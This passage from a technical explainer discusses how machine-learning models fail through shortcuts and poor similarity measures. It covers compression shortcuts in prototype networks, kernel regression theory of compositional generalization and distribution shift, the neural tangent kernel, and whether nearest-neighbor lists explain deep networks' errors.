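Spreading labels through a network of neighbors did work with those four models. The method connects the labeled examples and all the new recordings to their neighbors, then passes the labels along these connections. Accuracy dropped by only 1.5 to 2.6 points and was at least 95% on changed backgrounds. Recordings of the same sound evidently remained close enough for labels to pass between them, even when their backgrounds had moved them away from the class average. However, the method has to process many new recordings together, so it would not help with a single one. It also hardly narrowed the gap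 for a speech model whose embeddings separated the classes poorly.

These recordings are all artificial mixtures that lack the echoes and microphone differences of real recordings, so the gap may be larger or smaller in practice.

### Compression that people can't see

A person who examines the neighbors can notice a sandy background or listen for a vacuum cleaner. The objection is stronger for shortcuts that are nearly imperceptible. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) created such a shortcut in a set of photographs of 200 bird species that researchers commonly use to test ProtoPNet. They picked 100 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, leaving the other 100 unchanged. Something similar could happen by accident if a dataset combined photographs from several sources.

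The table shows the accuracy of ProtoPNets built on three standard networks. For the second and third columns, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species and tested on photographs that were either compressed in the same pattern or all original. For the last column, they compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, and tested on the originals.

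| Base network | Ordinary training | Half compressed, matching test | Half compressed, original test | Random compression, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 76.30 |

These numbers suggest that the networks used compression to narrow the choice to half of the species. Choosing among 100 species is easier than choosing among 200, which would explain why accuracy on matching photographs was higher than with ordinary training. If a network always assigned uncompressed photographs to the uncompressed species, it would misclassify every original photograph of the other 100 and get about 40% right overall. The networks did slightly better than that. Hoffmann and colleagues don't report accuracy for each species, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

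The prototypes did not reveal the problem. The network might match the bird's head in a compressed photograph, with high similarity, to a prototype showing a similar head. When the researchers replaced the photograph with its uncompressed original, which looks almost the same to a person, the similarity dropped sharply and different prototypes often became the best matches. Someone who saw only the first match would reasonably have concluded that the network recognized the head.

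Random compression during training broke the link between compression and species and restored most of the lost accuracy. The similarities also differed less between the two versions of a photograph, though still more than a person would expect.

Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that a network can rate patches as similar when they look completely different to people. By adding noise too faint to notice, they made a network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, though the network still predicted the correct species. They tried to relocate each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs. At least one attempt succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0% but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

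Ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to mislead a network, so this result provides little evidence about what causes a typical error. It matters more when someone has a motive to deceive. *Birds look like cars* (2025) warns that deliberately manipulating prototype networks can give their users a false sense of security.

### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

The way a match is displayed can mislead people even when the similarity is sensible. ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matched by enlarging its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, smoothing it into a heatmap, and drawing a box around the highest 5% of values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this assumes each grid position depends on the pixels at the corresponding place in the photograph.

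In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighboring values from the layer before, so a single position in the last layer can depend on a large region of the image, called its receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues found that the average receptive field was the entire image for most of the networks in earlier work on part-prototypes, and that the smallest was about 70% of the image. A match shown as a box around a bird's head may therefore also have depended on the branch behind the bird.

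The receptive field is an upper limit, because some pixels inside it may have almost no effect. The original heatmap is not based on any measurement of how much each pixel affects the result.

Their alternative, PixPNet, takes the embedding from an earlier layer, where the receptive fields are smaller, and colors the exact receptive field of each grid position according to that position's similarity to the prototype. Where receptive fields overlap, it uses the highest value. The researchers compared the two kinds of heatmap by starting with an image of random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels one at a time, beginning with the ones the heatmap ranked highest. A good heatmap should bring the similarity to the prototype back to its original value after only a few pixels. The table gives the results, in percent, for four versions of PixPNet on the bird photographs.

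| Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, original heatmap | Pixels needed, corrected heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 13.0 |
| 15.7 | 76.4 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| 52.5 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 32.0 |
| 70.4 | 80.1 | 92.9 | 43.4 |

The corrected heatmap was better in every case. Shrinking the receptive field from about 70% of the image to about 10% lowered accuracy by 5 points. A version whose receptive field covered the whole image reached 81.8% accuracy, but its heatmaps could not rule out any part of the photograph.

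Misplaced heatmaps also affect the corrections people make. If a prototype depends on something outside the highlighted region, a person using ProtoPDebug might forbid a harmless feature or approve a prototype that relies on a shortcut.

Better heatmaps may still not help people much. Carmichael and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the networks' measure of similarity differed from people's and the explanations did little to improve people's performance. They tested PixPNet only with automatic measures and note that it still needs studies with human participants.

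### Prototypes that stay on the same part

One reply to the objection is that better training can bring a network's similarity closer to people's. Researchers test this with two measures, using photographs in which people have marked each bird's parts. Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that match the same part in most photographs of their class, commonly at least 80%. Stability is how often a prototype still matches the same part after researchers add random noise to the photograph.

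Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, improved on ProtoPNet's scores by making prototypes compete. OPAL gives each class five prototypes, and at every position in the image, the activations of all the prototypes must add up to 1:

Aₖ(u) = exp(Gₖ(u)) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ(u))

Gₖ(u) is the network's raw output for prototype k at position u. Several prototypes can't all respond strongly to the same position, which encourages them to specialize in different parts. OPAL keeps each prototype's highest activation and predicts the class whose five prototypes have the largest total.

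The table compares OPAL with three other methods on birds. An ordinary network of the same design as OPAL's was 84.2% accurate. Some of the figures come from earlier publications, so the conditions were not identical.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 50.5 | 75.9 |

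LucidPPN's high consistency may be due to a separate model that finds the bird's parts during training. OPAL's consistency depended on the competition and the rule of keeping only the highest activation. When Carretero and colleagues removed both, consistency fell to 40.3 and stability to 65.1, while accuracy fell only to 85.0%. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can thus have prototypes of very different quality, and choosing the one with better prototypes need not reduce accuracy.

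This partly answers the objection, because designers can reduce the gap between a network's similarity and a person's by changing the network's design. But about half of OPAL's prototypes still failed the consistency test, and the scores cover only birds, because the other datasets in the comparison have no marked parts.

The scores also measure where a prototype matches, not what it responds to there. A prototype that always matched birds' heads in compressed images would count as consistent even if it depended on the compression. The scores also depend on how the match is drawn on the image. For one of Carmichael and colleagues' networks, consistency was 44.1 with the original heatmap and 69.5 with the corrected one, with the same prototypes. OPAL locates its matches by rescaling the grid to the size of the image, which relies on the assumption that PixPNet was designed to avoid.

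### What a list of neighbors still shows

An ordinary network with the same embedding could rely on the same shortcut, and its users would have no list of neighbors to examine. So although the objection limits what the list can explain, it is a reason to drop the list only if people trust the list too much.

Even when the embedding is at fault, the list of neighbors can show whether one has the wrong label and whether the vote was close. It can also help distinguish a missing case from a bad similarity measure. Suppose a model classifies a cow on sand as a camel. Someone can search the stored photographs for other cows on sand, by hand or with a different embedding, and check how close the model places them to the input. If there are none, the case is missing. If there are several but the model ranks them behind hundreds of camels, the similarity measure is the more likely cause.

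The neighbors can also reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the pictures, as long as someone has recorded the property it relies on. In the compression experiment, a person could have listed each neighbor's file quality next to its photograph. For medical images, the equivalent would be the hospital, the scanner and the date. Ten compressed neighbors from one species would prove very little, because every training photograph of that species was compressed. Stronger evidence would be neighbors that were nearly all compressed but came from many species that look different from each other.

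Changing only the suspected feature is still the best test, but someone has to think of the feature first. If a shortcut is invisible and nobody recorded it, the list may show that the model treats unrelated examples as similar, but not why.

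## Kernel models and failures predicted from the training set

In a kernel model, we can choose the similarity formula before training instead of leaving it hidden inside a network. The formula and the training set then determine every prediction, so we can work out in advance which new inputs the model will get wrong.

### How kernel regression fits its weights

Kernel regression uses the kernel sum f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with coefficients that minimize the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty on the size of f. There is an exact formula for the result, as Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*:

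f(x) = k(x) (K + δI)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the training labels, K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training example, I is the identity matrix, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. In the examples below, δ is 0, so the model fits every training label exactly.

This formula, unlike a vote among neighbors, accounts for how similar the training examples are to each other. Suppose pictures differ only in animal and background. Two pictures have a similarity of 1 if both match, 0.4 if one matches and 0 if neither does. The label is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The table shows the coefficients that fit the labels of two small training sets, and the score each model gives to a cow on sand.

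| Training set | Cow on pasture | Camel on pasture | Camel on sand | Score for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 1.67 | −1.67 | not included | 0.67 |
| Three pictures | 1.59 | −1.47 | −0.41 | 0.47 |

With two training pictures, the cow on sand shares its animal with the cow on pasture and nothing with the camel, so its score is 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67. Adding a third picture, a camel on sand, lowers the score to 0.4 × 1.59 − 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.47 because the two pictures share a background. The added picture is correctly labeled, but it makes sand count toward the camel label.

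Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyze both of these layouts in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* If S is the similarity of two pictures that share one component, the score is S/(1 − S) with two training pictures and 2S²/(1 − 2S²) with three. At S = 0.3, the extra picture lowers the score from 0.43 to 0.22. We can calculate these scores without testing the model on any pictures of cows on sand.

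### Error under distribution shift

For large datasets, it is more practical to predict the average error than to solve for each prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the average squared error when the training and test inputs come from different distributions.

They start by splitting the kernel into patterns, called eigenfunctions:

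K(x, x′) = Σ η_ρ φ_ρ(x) φ_ρ(x′)

Each pattern φ_ρ is a function of the input, and its eigenvalue η_ρ measures how strongly the kernel responds to it. Over the training distribution, the patterns are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The function that the model should learn is also a sum of patterns, Σ t_ρ φ_ρ(x). With n training examples, the model learns on average a share nη_ρ/(nη_ρ + κ) of pattern ρ, so it learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. The part it has not learned is

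u_ρ = κ t_ρ / (nη_ρ + κ)

With its terms regrouped, the main result is

error = Σ u_ρ O_ρσ u_σ + [γ′/(1 − γ)] · (ε² + Σ u_ρ²)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of patterns ρ and σ. The remaining terms are:

- O_ρσ is the average of φ_ρ(x)φ_σ(x) over the test distribution. Without a shift, it is 1 when ρ = σ and 0 otherwise.
- κ is an effective penalty, the solution of κ = λ + κ Σ η_ρ/(nη_ρ + κ), where λ is the penalty used in training.
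- γ is Σ nη_ρ²/(nη_ρ + κ)², and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by O_ρρ.
- ε² is the variance of random errors in the training labels.

The first part of the formula is the error of the average model, and the second is the error that comes from differences between random training sets.

For example, if two patterns have eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.001, and there are 100 training examples, λ = 0.99 and no label noise, then κ is 1. The model learns 91% of the strong pattern and 9% of the weak one. If the target contains one unit of each, the error without a shift is 0.84. The error rises to 3.32 if the weak pattern is twice as large in the test inputs, and falls to 0.015 if the weak pattern is absent from the test inputs. The model is the same in all three cases, so a distribution shift can help or hurt depending on whether the test inputs vary in ways the model has learned.

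Canatar and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They changed how often each image appeared in the test and found that some distributions gave lower error than an unshifted test, while others gave higher error. The formula closely matched the errors of both kernel regression and a trained network with 2,000 units per layer. They also optimized the training distribution for a training set of 30 examples. The best images to train on were close to the average of their class, but a distribution optimized for a small training set could do worse than others when the training set was larger.

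The formula also distinguishes two kinds of missing evidence. If a pattern has a small eigenvalue, the model will eventually learn it given more data from the same source. But if the training inputs never vary in some direction that affects the target, the resulting error remains no matter how many such examples the model trains on.

The formula requires the test distribution, which people rarely know in advance, and finding the patterns takes a lot of computation for large datasets. Its derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) uses another method to derive formulas for the same kind of shift in regression on random features.

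Karkada and colleagues found a way to estimate the patterns with less computation when the kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, as the Gaussian kernel does. They approximate each pattern by a polynomial in the directions along which the data vary. A pattern along one direction with variance v₁ has an eigenvalue of c₁v₁, and a product of two directions has an eigenvalue of c₂v₁v₂, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the kernel. The model therefore learns large, simple variations before small or complicated ones. For example, it could learn a background that fills most of a photograph before a small detail of the animal, although they did not test shortcuts.

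This approximation predicted how error falls with more data on three real image datasets. Networks whose features changed during training also learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

### Adding up familiar combinations

Average error doesn't show which new inputs a model will get wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld work this out for inputs made of separate components, such as a color and a shape. They call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. In such a representation, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. The model can't use other similarities, such as orange looking like red, so it can generalize only by recombining components.

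Their main theorem states that a kernel model with such a representation computes

f(x) = Σ f_J(x_J), summed over the combinations J that also occur in a training example

J can be a single component or several together, and x_J is the part of the input that J covers. To classify a large red circle after training on large red squares and small red circles, the model can use values for "large", "red", "circle", "large and red" and "red and circle". It has no value for "large and circle" or for all three together, because those combinations were not in the training set.

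The proof rearranges the kernel sum. The similarity of two inputs is a sum of contributions, one for each combination they share. Grouping the training examples by combination then gives f_J(x_J) as a constant times the sum of the coefficients of all training examples that contain x_J. If no training example contains x_J, the sum is empty and f_J(x_J) is zero.

With two components, the model can only score an unseen pair as f₁(first) + f₂(second). This is enough to learn an order. If A > B and B > C, the model can give each item a rank and compare A with C by subtracting their ranks.

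It is not enough to infer A = C from A = B and B = C. Suppose A, B and C are equivalent to each other, and so are D, E and F. The model should give a positive score to equivalent pairs and a negative score to others. Four unseen pairs then impose these conditions:

- A and C are equivalent: f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0
- D and F are equivalent: f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0
- A and F are not: f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0
- D and C are not: f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

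The first two conditions imply that f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F) is positive. The last two imply that the same sum is negative, so no choice of values can satisfy all four. The model can still reach perfect training accuracy by storing a separate value for each pair it has seen, so training accuracy does not reveal the failure.

### The memorization leak

Even when the correct answer is a sum of familiar parts, the model may not learn the right values for those parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied this with an addition task. Each of the two components stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the label is the sum of the two numbers. The training set contains every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set W of p numbers whose average is zero.

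As before, let two pairs have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, S if they share one component and 0 if they share none. The error on new pairs follows in four steps:

1. A new pair (v₁, v₂) shares v₁ with p training pairs and v₂ with another p. If b(v) is the sum of the coefficients of the p training pairs with v in a given position, the prediction is S·b(v₁) + S·b(v₂).
2. For a training pair (v, w), with w in W and v outside it, the prediction must equal v + w. If B(w) is the sum of the coefficients of all training pairs that have w in the same position, then v + w = S·b(v) + S·B(w) + (1 − 2S)·a(v, w). The last term is needed because the first two count the pair's own coefficient a(v, w) with a weight of 2S instead of 1.
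3. Add up this equation for all p numbers w in W. The numbers w sum to zero and so do the B(w), which leaves p·v = pS·b(v) + (1 − 2S)·b(v).
4. Therefore b(v) = pv/(1 + (p − 2)S), and the prediction for the new pair is m(v₁ + v₂), where

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model predicts 3.33 when the true sum is 5. With p = 3, m is 0.86 and the prediction is 4.29. The table gives m for other values.

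| | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| S = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorization leak. The penalty on the size of f favors spreading each training answer over every available feature, so part of it goes into a value for that exact pair. A new pair has no such value, so its prediction is too small. At S = 0.5 the representation has no features for whole pairs, so the leak disappears.

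According to the formula, more training pairs or a different kernel would reduce the error. It does not matter whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of W, although people often expect extrapolation to be harder. Adding layers can make the leak worse. In networks with random weights and ReLU units, a common type, S approaches 0 as the number of layers grows, and the model becomes a lookup table that can't generalize to new combinations.

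### The shortcut bias

The second failure occurs when the training set offers an easier rule than the correct one. In the context task of Lippl and Stachenfeld, each input has a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in context 1, and the second feature determines it in context 2. Each feature has six possible values, three for each category.

The test uses pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The hardest version of the task leaves all nine of these pairs out of training. In context 1, the training set then has 18 pairs in category 1 and nine in category 2. In context 2, the numbers are reversed. A model that uses only the context therefore classifies two thirds of the training set correctly, and it can memorize the rest.

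This shortcut is always wrong on the test pairs. In context 1 it predicts category 1, but the first feature indicates category 2. In context 2 it predicts category 2, but the second feature indicates category 1. A model that relies on the shortcut therefore scores 0%, which is below chance.

| Version | Feature pairs left out | Share of training set that context predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1 of 36 | 51% |
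| Middle | 4 of 36 | 56% |
| Hardest | 9 of 36 | 67% |

The theorem doesn't rule out success, because the correct rule is a sum of values for combinations of context and one feature, and the training set contains every such combination. In each version, every kernel model scored either 0% or 100% on the test pairs. In the hardest version, a model succeeded only if its representation emphasized pairs of components strongly enough relative to single components. In the easier versions, many more representations succeeded.

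Two models can therefore fit the same training set perfectly and give opposite answers to every test question. Changing the network's depth or type of unit can be enough to switch between them. Adding pairs that weaken the link between context and category might fix the failure, as might choosing a kernel that represents combinations more strongly. But a kernel that strongly represents whole inputs would make memorization easier.

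### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced each component with an image to test whether ordinary networks fail in the same ways. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and ResNets (a deeper type of convolutional network) and Vision Transformers (which compare patches across the whole image) on small photographs. They also varied the distance between the images. Convolutional layers combine nearby pixels, so images placed closer together should get a more joint representation, which corresponds to a lower S.

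| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses to new combinations are sums of values for familiar ones | Held closely |
| Predicted sums are too small by a constant factor | Held, with more scatter for ResNets and Vision Transformers |
| A greater distance between the images brings the factor closer to 1 | Held, but the effect was weak for Vision Transformers |
| A larger training set brings the factor closer to 1 | Held |
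| Extrapolation is no harder than interpolation | Held except at p = 4, where the factor was smaller for extrapolation |
| The context shortcut causes failure in the hardest version | Held, with accuracy below chance |

The theory did not predict the size of the errors. Convolutional networks with a higher S at the start of training generally had a larger factor m, but the relationship did not follow the formula. S also changed substantially during training, contrary to the theory's assumption. In a simpler version of the addition task without images, ReLU networks trained with W = {−4, 4} added new pairs perfectly, although the formula predicts a leak whenever S is below 0.5.

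The researchers also tested 1,800 existing models designed to represent features such as shape and position separately. Averaged over many tasks, the models' predictions were still roughly sums of familiar parts, but S did not predict which models had larger errors. Similarity in these models depended on more than the number of shared components. The theorem's restriction to sums therefore describes real networks better than the formula for m does.

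Results on the equivalence task disagreed most clearly with the kernel theory. Networks that started with large weights behaved like kernel models and could not infer A = C. Networks that started with very small weights could, because training gave equivalent items the same weights in each hidden unit. A network that learns its own features can therefore solve a task that is impossible for a fixed kernel. On an image version of the task, a convolutional network failed when the digits were on top of each other and improved as they moved apart.

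### An exception that distorts a ranking

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) extended the theory to a ranking with one exception. A model learns that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on to item 9, but also that item 6 beats item 4. It should memorize the exception and still infer, for example, that item 3 beats item 7.

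Their kernel model compares unseen pairs by rank, as it would without the exception. It also stores a separate value for each training pair, which lets it fit the exception. But the exception changes the ranks too. In the extreme case where the penalty applies only to the size of the ranks, the model centers items 1 to 4 around zero and does the same with items 6 to 9:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
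|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Item 3 now ranks below item 7, so the model gets this comparison wrong. The actual solution is a compromise, because memorizing items 4 to 6 with these ranks would incur a large penalty. Whether the error occurs depends on the kernel and the penalty. The model still gets pairs right when both items come before the exception or both come after it.

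To test this, Cheng and Lippl trained small Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 language models on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands would win. As predicted, the models were generally above chance on pairs from one side of the exception. On pairs from opposite sides, some models did well and others were wrong more than half the time. The researchers also trained only the final layer, with a penalty on changing its weights. People often use such penalties to improve generalization, but increasing this one eventually made the models systematically wrong about items 3 and 7.

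### When a deep network behaves as a kernel model

These theories apply exactly to a deep network only under particular conditions. A small training step on example x′ changes the network's weights, which also changes its output for another input x. The size of that side effect depends on the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight increased slightly.

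In very wide networks with standard starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, so Θ stays almost constant. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that the training equations then have an exact solution. The trained network is equivalent to kernel regression with a kernel that we can calculate before training. The drawback, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that with the kernel frozen, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects what it learns.

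Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the kernel changes to fit the task, which can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the regime depends on the width, the learning rate and the size of the starting weights, and that practical networks are often far from the lazy limit. The name "lazy" may be misleading, because *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that hidden layers as a whole still change in this regime, although earlier work on single neurons suggested otherwise.

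Domingos's theorem, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, covers both regimes. Its proof follows the output for one input x through training. In each small step, training example i changes this output by −Lᵢ′ · Θ(x, xᵢ) times the learning rate, where Lᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss increases with the output for example i. Adding up all the steps gives

final output = initial output − Σ ∫ Lᵢ′ Θ(x, xᵢ) dt

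Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Θ(x, xᵢ) over training. Dividing each example's total contribution by its path kernel gives a coefficient aᵢ, so the trained model's output is its initial output plus Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ). This formula is exact in the limit of infinitely small steps and approximate otherwise.

Domingos notes that the coefficients depend on x, while an ordinary kernel model uses the same coefficients for every input. This matters for diagnosis because a training example can affect the output even when its path kernel with x is zero. Suppose Θ(x, xᵢ) is 1 for the first half of training and −1 for the second half, and Lᵢ′ shrinks over that time. The path kernel is zero, but the two halves' contributions to the output do not cancel. Domingos gives an alternative form that avoids the division by including the loss in the kernel, but then the kernel no longer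 measures similarity alone.

The theorem allows Θ to change throughout training, and learning new representations is one way to change it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that deep networks work by discovering new representations, although Domingos also concluded that it does. The networks that learned equivalence are a counterexample to his conclusion, since they solved a task that no fixed kernel with the same structure could solve.

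When the kernel changes during training, the possible causes of an error are harder to tell apart. With a fixed kernel, adding a cow on sand to the training set leaves the similarities between all other pictures unchanged, so we can calculate what the new example contributes. In a network that learns features, the new example can also change how similar every other picture is to the input. A missing example can therefore cause a bad similarity measure. We also can't use the network's learned kernel to predict failures before training, because we don't know it until the network is trained. Training data attribution methods that use a kernel from a single point in training have a related limitation, since the kernel can be different at other points.

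The predictions can still be useful when the kernel changes. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained networks on digits rotated to eight angles, leaving out only the upright images of one digit. Three designs, including a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, did much worse on the missing images than on ordinary test images. More than 1,000 passes through the training data did not help.

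A fixed-kernel theory explains why. A kernel model classifies the missing images correctly only if they are close enough to slightly rotated images of the same digit, relative to their distance from images of other digits. It cannot use what it learned from rotations of one digit to classify rotations of another. The theory correctly predicted that more angles would help, because the remaining images would then be closer to the missing ones. Perin and Deny acknowledge that real networks' kernels change rapidly in the first few passes through the data, but the theory described the results well in all their experiments.

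### Kernels that learn features

Recursive Feature Machines are kernel models that learn their own similarity measure, while keeping it in a form that people can inspect. They measure the squared distance between two inputs as

(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

where M is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The method then repeats two steps:

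1. Fit kernel regression with the current M.
2. Calculate the gradient of the fitted function at each training example, which shows how the output changes with each input coordinate. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix, average these matrices, and use a power of the average as the new M.

Directions that strongly affect the output get more weight in the next round. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that one round can be enough when the target depends on only a few directions. The first fit mainly captures the simple part of the target, but its gradients already identify all the relevant directions.

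For the cow on sand, M could in principle shrink the background axis, as we did by hand. But the method estimates each axis's relevance from the training labels. Among the original six animals, background separated cows from camels almost as well as body shape did, so the method would probably not shrink it much. Learning the kernel doesn't remove a shortcut that works throughout the training set, but it does make the shortcut easier to find if the coordinates have meanings, because M would have a large weight for background.

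The method suits spreadsheets and other tables with named columns, and *xRFM* (2025) develops it for such data. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies it to other models to find directions in their internal activity that represent concepts. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method to narrow its gap to neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) shows that a kernel of this type can also fail predictably. The task was addition modulo 61, which works like a clock with 61 hours. The researchers trained the model on every pair of numbers except those of the form (a, a), such as (5, 5), and tested it on the missing pairs. Its test accuracy was 0%, although it had seen about 98% of all possible pairs.

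They then moved training pairs to the test set, which left the model with less data:

| Kernel | Pairs moved at random | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 98% |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0% |
| Quadratic | 100 | 62% |
| Quadratic | 200 | 91% |

This happened because the original training set was symmetric. Whenever it contained (a, b), it also contained (b, a), which has the same sum. The learned M represented only this symmetry, so the model could only infer b + a from a + b. That doesn't help with (a, a), which is its own mirror image. Moving a single pair without its mirror image broke the symmetry. When Tomàs and colleagues moved pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many they moved.

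In another experiment, they started the model with an M that represented only the mirror symmetry and trained it on a random half of all pairs. They predicted that it would correctly answer the mirror images of its training pairs and no other new pairs. In the cases they show, modulo 29, the prediction was right for every test pair.

The learned similarity measure caused the failure on (a, a), not the absence of those pairs from the training set. Starting with an M that represented a different symmetry raised test accuracy to 100% with the same training set. This diagnosis was possible because symmetries completely describe which pairs have the same sum. Most datasets, including those of ordinary photographs, have no such description, so this method of predicting failures does not directly apply to them.

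## Whether nearest neighbors explain a deep network's errors

Even when we can't predict a deep network's errors before training, we can list the training examples closest to an input in the trained network's embedding. People often present this list as an explanation of the network's prediction, but whether it is one depends on what they want to know.

### Three questions about an error

Someone investigating an error may want to know which training examples resemble the input, which ones the prediction depends on, or which change to the data would correct the error. In k-NN, the first two answers are closely tied because the examples closest to the input determine the prediction. In other models, all three answers can differ.

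To see this, we can fit a linear model to the six animals from the cow-on-sand example, with a label of +1 for cows and −1 for camels. Least squares gives

score = 1.22 − 0.24 · shape − 0.26 · background

The cow on sand at (1,5) gets a score of −0.34, so the model predicts camel. The table shows how the score changes if we remove one animal and refit the model.

| Removed animal | Distance from the cow on sand | New score |
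|---|---|---|
| Camel at (4,5) | 3.00 | −0.76 |
| Camel at (4,4) | 3.16 | −0.27 |
| Cow at (1,1) | 4.00 | −0.57 |
| Camel at (5,4) | 4.12 | −0.12 |
| Cow at (1,0) | 5.00 | −0.30 |
| Cow at (0,0) | 5.10 | −0.06 |

Removing the nearest animal, the camel at (4,5), makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, even though that camel looks like the reason for the mistake. It has the same label as the camel at (4,4) but stands on more sand, which keeps the model's weight on background down. Without it, that weight grows from 0.26 to 0.36. Removing the cow at (0,0), the animal farthest from the input, helps most.

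Removing any single example does not correct the error. Adding a cow on sand at (1,4) corrects it, raising the score to 0.77, but no ranking of the existing examples could have included that cow.

### Removing a network's nearest neighbors

Rajani and colleagues removed training pairs that were neighbors of many inputs, so their experiment could not show whether a particular prediction depends on its own neighbors. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tested this directly in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

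They first looked for the layer whose neighbors best match the network's predictions. For 1,000 test images from each set, they checked how often the single nearest training image had the label the network predicted.

| Layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96.2% | 32.8% |
| Last | 99.8% | 88.1% |

The nearest neighbor's label matched the network's prediction more often in each successive layer, so they used the last layer. Even there, the nearest CIFAR-10 image had a different label from the prediction about one time in eight. High agreement is also weak evidence that the prediction depends on the neighbor, because training pulls each class together in the last layer. Almost any nearby image would have the predicted label, whether or not it affected the prediction.

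For the removal test, they took 500 test images from each set. For each image, they deleted its k nearest neighbors from the training data, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the prediction changed. For comparison, they also deleted the images rated most important by influence functions, which are described below. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Number of images deleted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
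|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest | 21.2 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10, influential | 23 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| MNIST, nearest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, influential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Yadav and Chaudhuri deleted nearest neighbors from the training data and retrained, one CIFAR-10 prediction in five changed. Random variation between training runs is a more likely explanation than dependence on the neighbors, since two networks trained from different random starting weights disagree on many images anyway. Deleting 20 neighbors changed no more predictions than deleting one, and the loss fell for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 test images, although losing useful examples should raise it. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they retrained with nothing deleted, so we can't tell how many changes the deletions caused. They suggest that the remaining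 images contain enough of the same information, which could explain why most predictions stayed the same but not why a fifth of them changed.

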